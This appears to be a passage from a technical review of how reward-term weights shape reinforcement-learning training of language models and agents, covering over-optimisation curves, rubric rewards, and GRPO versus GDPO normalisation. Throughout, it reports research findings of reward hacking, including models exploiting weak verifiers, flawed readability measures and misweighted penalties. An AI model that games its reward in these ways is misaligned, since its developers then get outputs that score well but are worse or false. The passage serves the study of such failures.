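The covariance at a weight of 0 is also a poor guide to larger weights. It is 0.16, and extending that trend in a straight line gives an average U of about 1.84 at a weight of 3, but the actual figure is 0.51. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same problem in a traffic simulation. The proxy reward was correlated with the true reward under normal driving, but optimising it led cars to stop indefinitely on motorway on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the original data contained almost no situations in which the correlation failed.

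Without the KL penalty in the chatbot example, any positive weight on warmth would make the flattering reply the only optimal one, and the average of U would be −1. The intermediate optimum exists only because the penalty keeps the policy near a reference model that rarely flatters.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the same condition for a method that leaves the network's weights unchanged. The model writes several responses, and the method picks one at random, with higher proxy scores given better odds. As the preference for high scores gets stronger, true quality peaks where its covariance with the proxy score is zero. They also describe cases where quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls and then recovers.

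Their theorem that there is at most one turning point, whatever the true reward, is too strong. Take four responses with proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true values of 0, 1, 0 and 1, each initially far rarer than the one before. As the weight grows, each response in turn becomes the most common, so average quality rises, falls and rises again. A single peak does follow if true quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and then falls, as in the chatbot example. Without knowing that true quality follows this pattern, a designer who sees average quality start to fall can't rule out that a higher weight would raise it again.

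### Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the law geometrically. The paper represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is then a point in a space with one axis for every combination of state and action. The attainable policies form a flat-sided shape without dents, as on the earlier chart of speed and care. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected return depends on how far it lies in that direction.

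The proxy and the true reward point in slightly different directions. If training starts inside the shape and the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, following the proxy at first also increases the true return. Eventually the policy reaches a wall. Training then continues along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy most, which may lead away from the true reward. Each new wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly and the risk of losing true reward grows.

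Reweighting changes the direction of the reward. Suppose two terms pull in perpendicular directions with equal strength and deserve equal weight. Weighting them 3 to 1 turns the reward by about 27 degrees, and no ratio of positive weights turns it by more than 45. Overweighting one of these terms therefore always helps at first when training starts from a policy inside the shape. Any harm comes later, when the walls limit what the agent can do. If the terms pull against each other, the reward can turn further and the early benefit may never appear.

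The covariance formula gives a smooth version of the same account, without hard limits. Some responses instead become so rare that little probability is left to take from them. This is why the chatbot's path gradually changes direction once it almost never gives blunt replies.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the effect is in small simulated worlds, including grids up to 14 squares wide and randomly generated environments. They drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random and mixed them in different proportions to make proxies, which amounts to giving an irrelevant term more and more weight. They then optimised each proxy increasingly strongly. The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 results. This percentage depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often developers should expect the problem, but it shows that an incorrect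 balance often does no harm of this kind. Pan and colleagues' misweighting experiments, described later, address the question in more realistic simulations.

The geometry also gives a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, and the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy. Once φ and θ add up to more than 90 degrees, the true reward could begin to fall. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is cos φ times its maximum, so this happens when the gain drops below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop once the gain falls below half of its maximum.

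In experiments that used the rule with the correct angle, the true return never fell during training. But the rule is designed for the worst case, and stopping early lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Designers also rarely know the angle, so they have to estimate an upper limit for it. If their estimate is too small, the rule no longer guarantees that the true return won't fall.

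### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues' experiments with a "gold" reward model, mentioned earlier, are the main measurements of this pattern in language models. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies, trained on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, had between 3 million and 3 billion. As a measure of how far the language model had moved they used d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

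gold score = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxy models had a smaller b and almost the same a, so their peak came later and was higher. The researchers fitted a similar curve, d·(a − b·d), for choosing the best of n responses. They had worked out its form from data with n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they raised n to 60,000.

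A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. The size of the KL penalty made no clear difference to the gold score at a given distance, so increasing the penalty was like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. The finding suggests that scaling up all the reward weights together, which is equivalent to weakening the penalty, moves a model further along the same curve of gold score against distance. Raising a single weight changes the reward itself, and therefore the curve.

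The decline also helps identify the kind of error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is U plus random noise that is unrelated to U among the reference model's responses. The factor exp(w·(U + noise)/β) splits into one part for U and one for the noise, so the two remain unrelated at every weight. The covariance of U with the proxy is then the variance of U, which is never negative. Such noise wastes some of the optimisation but cannot make average quality fall. Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a model with normally distributed quality, and infer that their falling curves must have another cause. For average quality to fall, the error must be related to quality, as when a few bad responses score very highly.

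Their measurements rely on one model to judge another, but later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the relation between distance and quality, but did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Evidently, a model can still exploit other side traits when one known trait is controlled.

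Khalaf and colleagues ran an experiment like Gao's, using small proxy models trained on the preferences of an established reward model, and in some runs quality again rose and then fell. In a separate test, they made the proxy wrong only about the 5% of responses it scored highest. Once there were about 50 responses to choose from, tuning the selection method to be less greedy still raised the average true reward by 10% compared with always picking the top-scoring response.

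Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert's *Lecture 9* explains that an over-optimised model earns more of the proxy reward even on prompts held back for testing. Measuring the same reward on new prompts therefore will not reveal the decline in quality.

### Errors at the top of the scale and rubric rewards

Zhang and colleagues used the exponential formula to calculate which reward errors do the most damage. They assume that the true quality of the reference model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy reassigns these same values among the responses. The tenth of responses with the highest proxy scores receives about 15% of the probability when β is 1 and about 63% when β is 0.1. The result of strong optimisation, where β is small, therefore depends mostly on whether the proxy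 ranks the best responses correctly. By their calculations, a proxy that is right about the top 10% and wrong about the rest comes close to the best possible result at moderate distances from the reference model. With a proxy that reverses the order at the top, results can look acceptable at first and then collapse.

They tested the idea with rubric-based rewards, which have become common for tasks without a single checkable answer. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, such as whether a medical answer names the right diagnosis. A second model, the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the summed weight of the criteria met divided by the summed weight of all the criteria. Each criterion is therefore a reward term, and because of the division, adding one reduces the influence of the others.

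Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on such rubrics. They refined some of the rubrics by asking a language model how excellent responses differed and adding those differences as criteria. On health questions, the trained model's win rate against a stronger Qwen3 model rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 34.4% with the most refined ones. In longer runs, refining the rubrics delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. Models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the refined rubrics declined only at a late stage. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the winners, which may have inflated the results, although scores also improved on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors.

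In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish a verifier's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the verifier's marks. With a weak verifier on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger verifier, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept improving.

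The stronger verifier solved only part of the problem. The three judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without them. In the ratings without rubrics, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether its content was correct or on leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

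This looks like overspecialisation in completeness, with length and false claims as side traits. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational and suggest changing the weight of each type of criterion as a next step. They also trained only one model for each setting. The steady rise on HealthBench doesn't refute the judges' verdict, since HealthBench also gives about three quarters of its weight to things an answer should contain.

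Judge bias is another possible explanation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which compares a training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps, argues that a fixed bias can only shift a judge's whole curve up or down, so it cannot make one judge's curve fall while the other's rises. But a bias against long answers is not fixed in this sense, because the penalty grows as training makes the answers longer. Such a bias could therefore explain part of the fall in overall quality, though it less easily explains the fall in factual correctness. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that existing remedies mostly act during training and do not repair defects in the rubric.

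### How real training departs from the formula

The formulas describe the exact optimum, which real training seldom reaches, but they are still relevant when training stops early. An idealised algorithm that multiplied each response's probability by exp(η·R(y)) at every step, for some small η, would pass through the same series of policies as the formula, with more steps corresponding to a smaller β. This helps explain why Gao and colleagues saw a peak during training even with the KL penalty switched off.

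Actual algorithms follow this path only roughly, because they learn from a few sampled responses at a time. If a trait appears in 1% of responses and the algorithm samples eight responses to a prompt, the chance that any of them has the trait is only about 8%. A rare trait may therefore go unrewarded for a long time, and two runs with the same weights may differ in when it starts to spread quickly. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data and a perfectly optimised policy, and that errors in either could alter the amplification it predicts.

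The formula also treats every prompt separately. If a term rewards playful language only in requests for stories, the optimum for legal questions does not change. A real network uses the same parameters for both, so an update that makes stories more playful can also change legal answers. Wang and colleagues review evidence that shortcuts learned on one task carry over to others, and the mentions of goblins in OpenAI's chat models, discussed later, show how widely an odd verbal habit can spread. The covariance on the rewarded prompts can explain why such a trait began to grow, but it cannot be used to predict how common the trait will become on other prompts.

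## Why the weight that is set differs from the weight that takes effect

The formulas for the best policy use each weight exactly as the designers set it. A training algorithm, however, works from only a few scored responses to each prompt, and a reward term influences the update only if those responses score differently on it. A term's effective weight therefore depends on how much its scores vary across those responses as well as on its set weight, and can change during training even when the set weight doesn't.

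### Weight times spread

Suppose a chatbot writes four answers to a question, and all four score 0.8 for politeness. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each answer's total reward, so politeness adds nothing to any answer's advantage, whether its weight is 1 or 100.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, derive the general rule by writing each score as

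r_k = μ_k + σ_k·z_k

Here μ_k is the group's average on term k, and σ_k is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around that average. The standardised score z_k is the number of standard deviations by which a response lies above or below the average. Subtracting the group's average from the weighted sum removes every μ and leaves

R − average of R = w1·σ1·z1 + w2·σ2·z2 + ... + wn·σn·zn

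All the standardised scores have the same spread, so the effective weight of term k is w_k·σ_k, its set weight times its standard deviation. Bai and colleagues state this result for rewards summed without set weights, where GRPO in effect weights each term by its standard deviation.

Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while politeness has a weight of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Multiplying each weight by its standard deviation gives effective weights of 0.5 and 0.15, so correctness has more than three times the influence of politeness despite having a third of the weight. A designer who sees no improvement in politeness might raise its weight to 10, which makes the two effective weights equal. That weight is about right at first, but if the model then starts to vary its tone more and the standard deviation of politeness grows to 0.2, its effective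 weight becomes 2, four times that of correctness.

Changing a term's unit also reweights it. Converting a readability score from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 100 multiplies its effective weight by 100.

A pass/fail term with pass rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when half the responses pass, about 0.22 when 5% or 95% pass, and about 0.1 when 1% or 99% pass. The term has the most influence on training when the model passes half the time, and its influence shrinks as the model masters the skill. This matches the earlier result that a term rises fastest where its variance is largest.

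### Equal weights, unequal pull

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward term's influence by its correlation with the advantage. If the terms are independent, this correlation is the term's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For two independent terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage follows the second term almost exactly.

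They tested the consequences on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy (measured by BLEURT) and one for readability. The two rewards were set to the same weight, but readability consistently had the larger standard deviation in the training runs they plotted. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred its translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time. One output scored 0.99 for readability by using no Japanese characters. When the researchers gave both rewards the same standard deviation, the model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy, and the judge preferred its translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time.

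This is overspecialisation even though nobody raised a weight. A flawed measure contributed, since text in another language scored 0.99 on a test of readable Japanese. The imbalance did not always spoil the overall result. The Japanese model Sarashina also lost accuracy under GRPO, but the judge still preferred its translations to the original's 66% of the time.

A reward term's wide spread doesn't show that it is informative. In another test, Ichihara and colleagues had an agent choose among 50 actions using three rewards that tracked the same underlying value with different amounts of noise. The noisiest reward had a standard deviation of 10, and the most precise had one of 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, even though they measured an action's value more accurately.

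*Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in training without correct answers to check against. One reward was based on voting among the model's answers and ranged from 0 to 1. The other measured the model's certainty and had a much larger scale. When the researchers added the rewards before normalising them, the certainty reward outweighed the voting reward in the gradient roughly tenfold, and accuracy on later tests fell.

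### What the shared denominator does

GRPO also divides by the spread of the total reward:

A = (R − average of R) / standard deviation of R

If only correctness varies within a group, its standardised score enters the advantage with a coefficient of 1. If the designers add a reward for clarity that is independent of correctness and has the same weighted spread, the variances add. The standard deviation in the denominator therefore grows by a factor of √2, and the coefficient on correctness falls from 1 to about 0.71, although its weight has not changed. With ten such terms in total, the coefficient is about 0.32.

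Raising an existing weight has the same side effect. Tripling the weight on clarity raises its coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95 and lowers the coefficient on correctness from 0.71 to 0.32, so most of the change comes from weakening correctness.

Under GRPO, doubling every weight doesn't change the advantages, because the numerator and denominator both double. In the exact formulas with a KL penalty, doubling all the rewards let the model move further from the reference model. GRPO's division cancels this effect, so a developer who wants a weaker penalty has to lower β.

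The denominator also depends on how the terms vary together. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the variance of the total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its terms. For two terms with equal weighted spread and correlation ρ, each coefficient is 1/√(2 + 2ρ). It is 0.58 if ρ is 0.5, 0.71 if ρ is 0, 1 if ρ is −0.5 and 2.24 if ρ is −0.9. When the correlation is strongly negative, the total is nearly constant, and GRPO magnifies the differences that remain.

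Consider four answers scored on correctness and brevity, each with a weight of 1.

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.73 |
| Long and correct | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.58 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.58 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.58 |

The advantages are the same as if one answer had scored 1 on everything and the others 0. If the difference of 0.02 is noise in the brevity score, the whole update is noise too. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) gives this danger as one reason for avoiding a shared denominator.

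Negative covariance with other terms can even lower a term that has a positive weight. In Ichihara and colleagues' general formula, the correlation between a term and the advantage has the same sign as the term's variance plus its covariances with the other terms. Suppose the weighted standard deviation of brevity is twice that of correctness, and their correlation is −0.6. If the variance of correctness is 1, its covariance with brevity is −1.2 and the sum is −0.2, so the update favours answers that are slightly less correct than average.

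Hu and colleagues note that the shared denominator scales all the terms in a group equally, so their relative influence on that prompt still depends on each term's weight times its spread. The denominator does change how much the prompt counts relative to other prompts and to the KL penalty. A single term with a wide spread can control this scaling. In their example with three rewards, one reward accounts for about 91% of the variance of the total, although it is only weakly correlated with the other two.

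### Normalising each term separately

Ichihara and colleagues' remedy was to standardise each term before adding them up. Liu and colleagues, in work at NVIDIA published in January 2026, proposed a similar method called Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO. It divides each term's deviation from the group average by that term's own standard deviation, and only then applies the weights:

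A_sum = w1·z1 + w2·z2 + ... + wn·zn

The last step rescales these sums over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the advantages from growing as designers add reward terms. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses and two pass/fail rewards. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071, so GRPO gives advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the other response passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2. The deviations from the average and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages don't change. Totals of 1 and 2 also give the same advantages.

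GDPO distinguishes these cases. When the responses differ on one test, only that test contributes, and the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. When one response passes both tests and the other passes neither, the contributions add up, and the advantages double to −1.4142 and 1.4142.

At equal weights, GDPO does not recover the signal that GRPO loses when three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one test and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, despite claims that it does. GRPO loses the signal because every response has a total of 1. GDPO standardises the scores on each test separately, but each response passes exactly one test, so its two standardised scores are equal and opposite and add up to zero. The same happens whenever two equally weighted terms mirror each other.

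*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous scores for image captions, such as precision, coverage and fluency. Under GRPO, when the other captions in the group are fixed, a caption's advantage depends only on its total, so very different mixtures of precision and coverage can receive the same advantage. But any weighted sum treats equal totals alike, and designers who chose their weights carefully may want that. Within one group, GDPO is also a weighted sum of the raw scores, with each weight w_k replaced by w_k/σ_k. This gives a weight the same meaning whatever the term's scale, but the relative weights of the raw scores then change from prompt to prompt. With eight responses, the gap between passing and failing a test is 2 standard deviations if four pass, but about 3 if only one does.

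Dropping GRPO's denominator, which means subtracting the average without rescaling, would also separate totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but it is not a safe substitute. Liu and colleagues tried it in tool calling, where a model has to choose software functions, fill in their arguments and put its response in a required format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Over five runs with a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters, the share of correctly formatted responses averaged 76.3% under GRPO, 80.7% under GDPO and 0% without the denominator.

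### A weight that hardly mattered

Unequal spreads may not be the only obstacle, because Liu and colleagues' experiment with length weights, mentioned earlier as a case of failed emphasis, shows that weights may not work as expected even under GDPO. The experiment used DeepSeek-R1-7B with a limit of 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table adds the accuracy on AIME problems and the results under GDPO.

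| Length weight | Overlong, GRPO | Accuracy, GRPO | Overlong, GDPO | Accuracy, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 50.2% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 51.2% | 1.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 0.8% | 53.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 53.3% | 3.9% | 54.7% |

Under GDPO, too, halving the length weight barely changed how often responses ran too long. Even with a quarter of the correctness reward's weight, the length reward removed nearly all the overlong responses. The smallest differences in the table mean little. The change from 2.1% to 2.5% under GRPO is two responses out of 480, since the researchers sampled 16 responses to each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME set.

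The earlier analysis of optimal policies suggests a further reason, besides the difference in difficulty that Liu and colleagues blame. If the model can produce a short, correct answer to a problem, that answer earns full marks on both terms and is best at any positive weights. The length weight then affects how quickly the model learns to give such answers, and 500 training steps may have been enough at all four settings. The weights affect the optimum only for problems where the model needs more than 4,000 tokens to answer correctly. A designer who wants a weight to control the balance therefore needs terms that compete, or a different reward, such as a length reward that only correct answers can earn.

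### Terms that saturate

The training curves for a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, show the effect of this difference in difficulty over time. With equal weights, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO. Correctness fell meanwhile, so the model first specialised in being brief. Correctness then recovered, more so under GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO began to fall again, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply even though the average length reward stayed close to its maximum.

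After training with GRPO, the model solved 23.1% of AIME problems, down from 29.8% before training. With GDPO, it solved 29.4%. On the easier AMC problems, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.5% with GRPO and to 69.0% with GDPO. Shorter answers therefore reduced accuracy mainly on the harder problems.

Liu and colleagues attribute GRPO's late decline to inaccurate advantages. A simple calculation for a nearly saturated term is consistent with part of this explanation. Suppose that one of 16 responses is too long and that half of the 16 are correct, independently of length. Under GRPO, the length term contributes about −1.7 to the overlong response's advantage. Under GDPO, it contributes about −3.9 before the rescaling over the batch and at least 2.7 in magnitude afterwards. GDPO thus penalises rare violations more strongly, which may be why its longest responses continued to get shorter.

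Saturation can also let a minor term determine the advantage. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1, and brevity has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. In a group where half the answers are correct, the effective weights are 0.5 and 0.02, and brevity enters GRPO's advantage with a coefficient of about 0.04. When every answer in a group is correct, only brevity varies, and its coefficient rises to 1. This happens on more prompts as the model improves, so brevity gains influence even though it was only meant to break ties.

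The same jump occurs on hard prompts where every answer is wrong, and the update then favours the shortest wrong answer. This may have contributed to the collapse that *OrderGrad* reports under a small length penalty.

GDPO limits the jump because its last rescaling uses the whole batch. In a group where all the answers are correct, the coefficient on brevity stays at roughly 0.1 as long as correctness varies in most other groups. It rises to about 0.2 if correctness varies in only a quarter of them.

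### Terms that rarely vary

A reward the model almost never earns has the same problem as one it almost always earns. If either 5% or 95% of responses pass a test, the chance that eight independent responses include both passes and failures is about 34%. In the other two thirds of groups, all eight responses get the same result, so the term contributes nothing.

*SMOPD*, which trains a separate teacher for each reward, gives an example with eight groups of four responses. A finely graded reward varies within every group, while a pass/fail reward varies within only one. Normalising the rewards separately gives the pass/fail reward its full influence in that group, but it has no influence in the other seven, where all four responses score the same. Its average influence over the batch is therefore an eighth of what it would be if it varied within every group.

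In tool-calling experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B, equal weights on accuracy and format produced correctly formatted responses only 5.0% of the time under GRPO and 8.8% under GDPO. Weights of 0.1 on accuracy and 0.9 on format raised this to 97.5%. The accuracy reward did not fall: it was 1.771, compared with 1.761 for equal weights under GDPO. Learning both skills therefore required weights that seem lopsided.

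Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, though. Liu and colleagues' runs with the same base model and equal weights reached about 80% correct formatting on another test, even though they used only four responses per prompt, which should have made useful variation rarer. The experiments in *SMOPD* with a 3-billion-parameter model reached 97.5% with equal weights under both methods. Whether training begins to improve a sparse reward evidently depends on the model and the training settings, so a weight that works in one run may fail in another.

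### The limits of separate normalisation

GDPO gives every reward term the same spread, which is its main strength but also a source of error. Suppose four responses score 0.900, 0.900, 0.900 and 0.901 for fluency. Under GRPO, this difference is negligible beside a pass/fail test. GDPO normalises fluency separately, so the scores become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, as large as those from a test that only the last response passed. With only two responses, any difference becomes −0.7071 and 0.7071. Implementations usually add a small constant ε to the denominator. Chen and colleagues note that this stabilises a reward that is nearly constant within a group. However, ε suppresses noise only if the spread is small compared with ε.

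The same caution applies to methods that adjust the weights automatically. *DVAO* (2026), which sets its weights from the variance within each group, warns that it may increase the weight of a reward whose variance is mostly noise, and that groups of four or fewer may give unreliable estimates.

Bai and colleagues also found that, in mixed training on mathematics, code, writing and instructions, the advantages often concentrated on one response when there were pass/fail scores, ties or outliers. For instance, if one response in eight passes a test, it receives half of the total absolute advantage from that test, and the other seven share the rest. A lucky guess or a marking error can dominate what the model learns from the prompt.

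Reward terms that overlap count the same information more than once. The code-writing rewards used by Hu and colleagues include checks for valid syntax, successful compilation, a run without errors and passing all the tests, each of which requires the previous one. If two checks agree on every response in a group, normalising them separately gives their shared signal the sum of their weights. Even if a designer gives each check a small weight, the overlap makes the checks together count for more than any one weight suggests.

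GDPO does not prevent dilution either. The sum of n independent standardised terms with equal weights has a standard deviation of √n, and GDPO divides by this when it rescales over the batch. If every term varies in every group, adding one equally weighted term to correctness therefore lowers the coefficient on correctness from 1 to about 0.71. With five terms in total, the coefficient is about 0.45.

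*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, attributes a failed run in which GDPO normalised five rewards to such dilution. Three further variants also failed to beat the baseline, in which the other rewards depended on correctness. The paper concludes that normalising every reward alike destroys the priority of correctness. The evidence is limited, because one variant crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory. A designer can restore that priority by setting unequal weights in GDPO. But someone who switches from GRPO and keeps the old weights may remove a priority that came from the larger spread of the correctness reward.

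The size of the benefit also varies between tasks. Hu and colleagues compared the two methods on four programming benchmarks, using seven rewards and Qwen2.5-Coder models of four sizes. They also tested their own method, CorrGRPO, which keeps each term's weighted spread and changes only the shared denominator, where it replaces covariances with correlations.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
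|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

The figures are average shares of programs that passed all their tests. GDPO clearly beat GRPO only at the largest size, by 1.6 points. CorrGRPO did best at every size without equalising the terms' pulls, which suggests that unequal spreads are not always the main problem. But its denominator also changes the overall size of the updates, so the comparison does not separate the effect of correlations from the effect of a different step size.

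## Experiments that changed the weights

Researchers have also changed the weights in actual training runs and measured how the agents behaved. These results are harder to interpret than the formulas, because a run can fail for reasons unrelated to its weights. The earliest experiments used simulations, where researchers could write down the true objective.

### Misweighted rewards in four simulations

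Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards, four of them misweighted, for four simulations: motorway traffic, epidemic response, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing. To see how more capable agents behaved, they mainly enlarged the neural networks, multiplying the number of parameters by 100 to 10,000.

| Simulation | Fault in the weights | Did larger networks lower the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
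| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too light | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too light | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic response | Health cost counts for too little | No |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts for too little | No |

Five of the nine rewards lowered the true reward, four of them abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Only one of the four misweighted rewards did harm, compared with four of the five that used the wrong measure or covered too small an area. In these simulations, then, measuring the wrong thing was more often harmful than misweighting, although nine hand-made examples cannot establish a general rate.

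One reward that Pan and colleagues put in the "wrong measure" group is also a case of reweighting. In the epidemic simulation, the agent decides how strict social distancing should be, and this reward left out political cost, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of infection. They overspecialised in the two remaining terms, keeping intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low but incurring a political cost that the true reward counted.

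A "no" in the table applies only to the network sizes tested. The Riverraid reward did harm after longer training, although the proxy and the true reward rose together at first. The traffic results are also less clear than the table suggests. For a separate test of detection methods, one of the researchers labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. Of the policies trained on misweighted traffic rewards, 7 out of 10 were labelled problematic on a motorway with a merging lane, and 9 out of 12 at a bottleneck. The labels are relative, so they do not contradict the table, but they suggest that policies trained on a misweighted reward can differ considerably in quality.

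These results date from 2022 and come from small networks. Karwowski and colleagues later ran tests in random worlds and also found that putting too much weight on an irrelevant term often did not make performance rise and then fall. Recent experiments with language models have found larger effects, but the evidence about their cause is weaker.

### Penalties for side effects

If a penalty has too little weight, the agent may neglect whatever the penalty protects, but too much weight can stop it from doing its task. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) measured this in a grid world that follows Conway's Game of Life, where each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns three points for each live cell it creates in a marked square and one point for each unwanted red cell it removes. It earns nothing for nearby green patterns, which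 a careless agent destroys.

The researchers subtracted a penalty for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the level, apart from the goals and the agent's position. Some levels were static until the agent acted, while others contained spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. Each table entry lists the share of the task the agent completed, followed by the damage to green patterns, where 0 means none.

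| Penalty per cell | Creating, static | Removing, static | Creating, with spawners | Removing, with spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.76 / 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.70 / 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.10 | – | – |

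On static levels, a moderate penalty worked reasonably well. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered the creating agent's task performance by 6 percentage points and reduced the damage by 0.14. Raising it further to 1.5 lowered performance by another 16 points and reduced the damage by only 0.08. At that setting the agent usually used up the 1,000 steps allowed for a level. Wainwright and Eckersley favour a penalty of 1 for both static tasks and report that larger penalties push agents towards inaction.

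With spawners, raising the removing agent's penalty from 0 to 0.5 slightly reduced damage to green patterns but perversely increased disruption of the yellow ones from 0.09 to 0.91. Disruption of yellow patterns is normally about 0.1 even if the agent leaves them alone. The new yellow cells did not exist at the start of the level, so the agent recovered points by destroying them. The average level length also rose from 131 steps to 988. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that each new level soon brought large penalties, which discouraged the agent from finishing the current one.

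The agent overspecialised in keeping the board as it was, and a flawed measure made this worse. The result is consistent with the proof that, at the optimum, giving a term more weight cannot worsen that term. The proof applies to the penalised quantity, which is the difference from the starting state, but the test compared the board with what would have happened without the agent.

In a third task, the agent only had to find the exit, which earned one point. A penalty of 0.1 per altered cell cut its success rate from 64.0% to 6.7%, and one of 0.2 cut it to 3.4%. The damage did not fall, and its average score was 0.62 with no penalty, 0.65 at 0.1 and 0.75 at 0.2. Even at 0.1, ten altered cells cancel the reward for reaching the exit, and many cells on these levels change on their own, so the total penalty can outweigh the reward.

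Wainwright and Eckersley appear to have tested one trained agent per setting, on 100 levels played ten times each. Small differences, such as the removing agent's slight recovery between penalties of 1.5 and 2, may therefore be due to chance in training.

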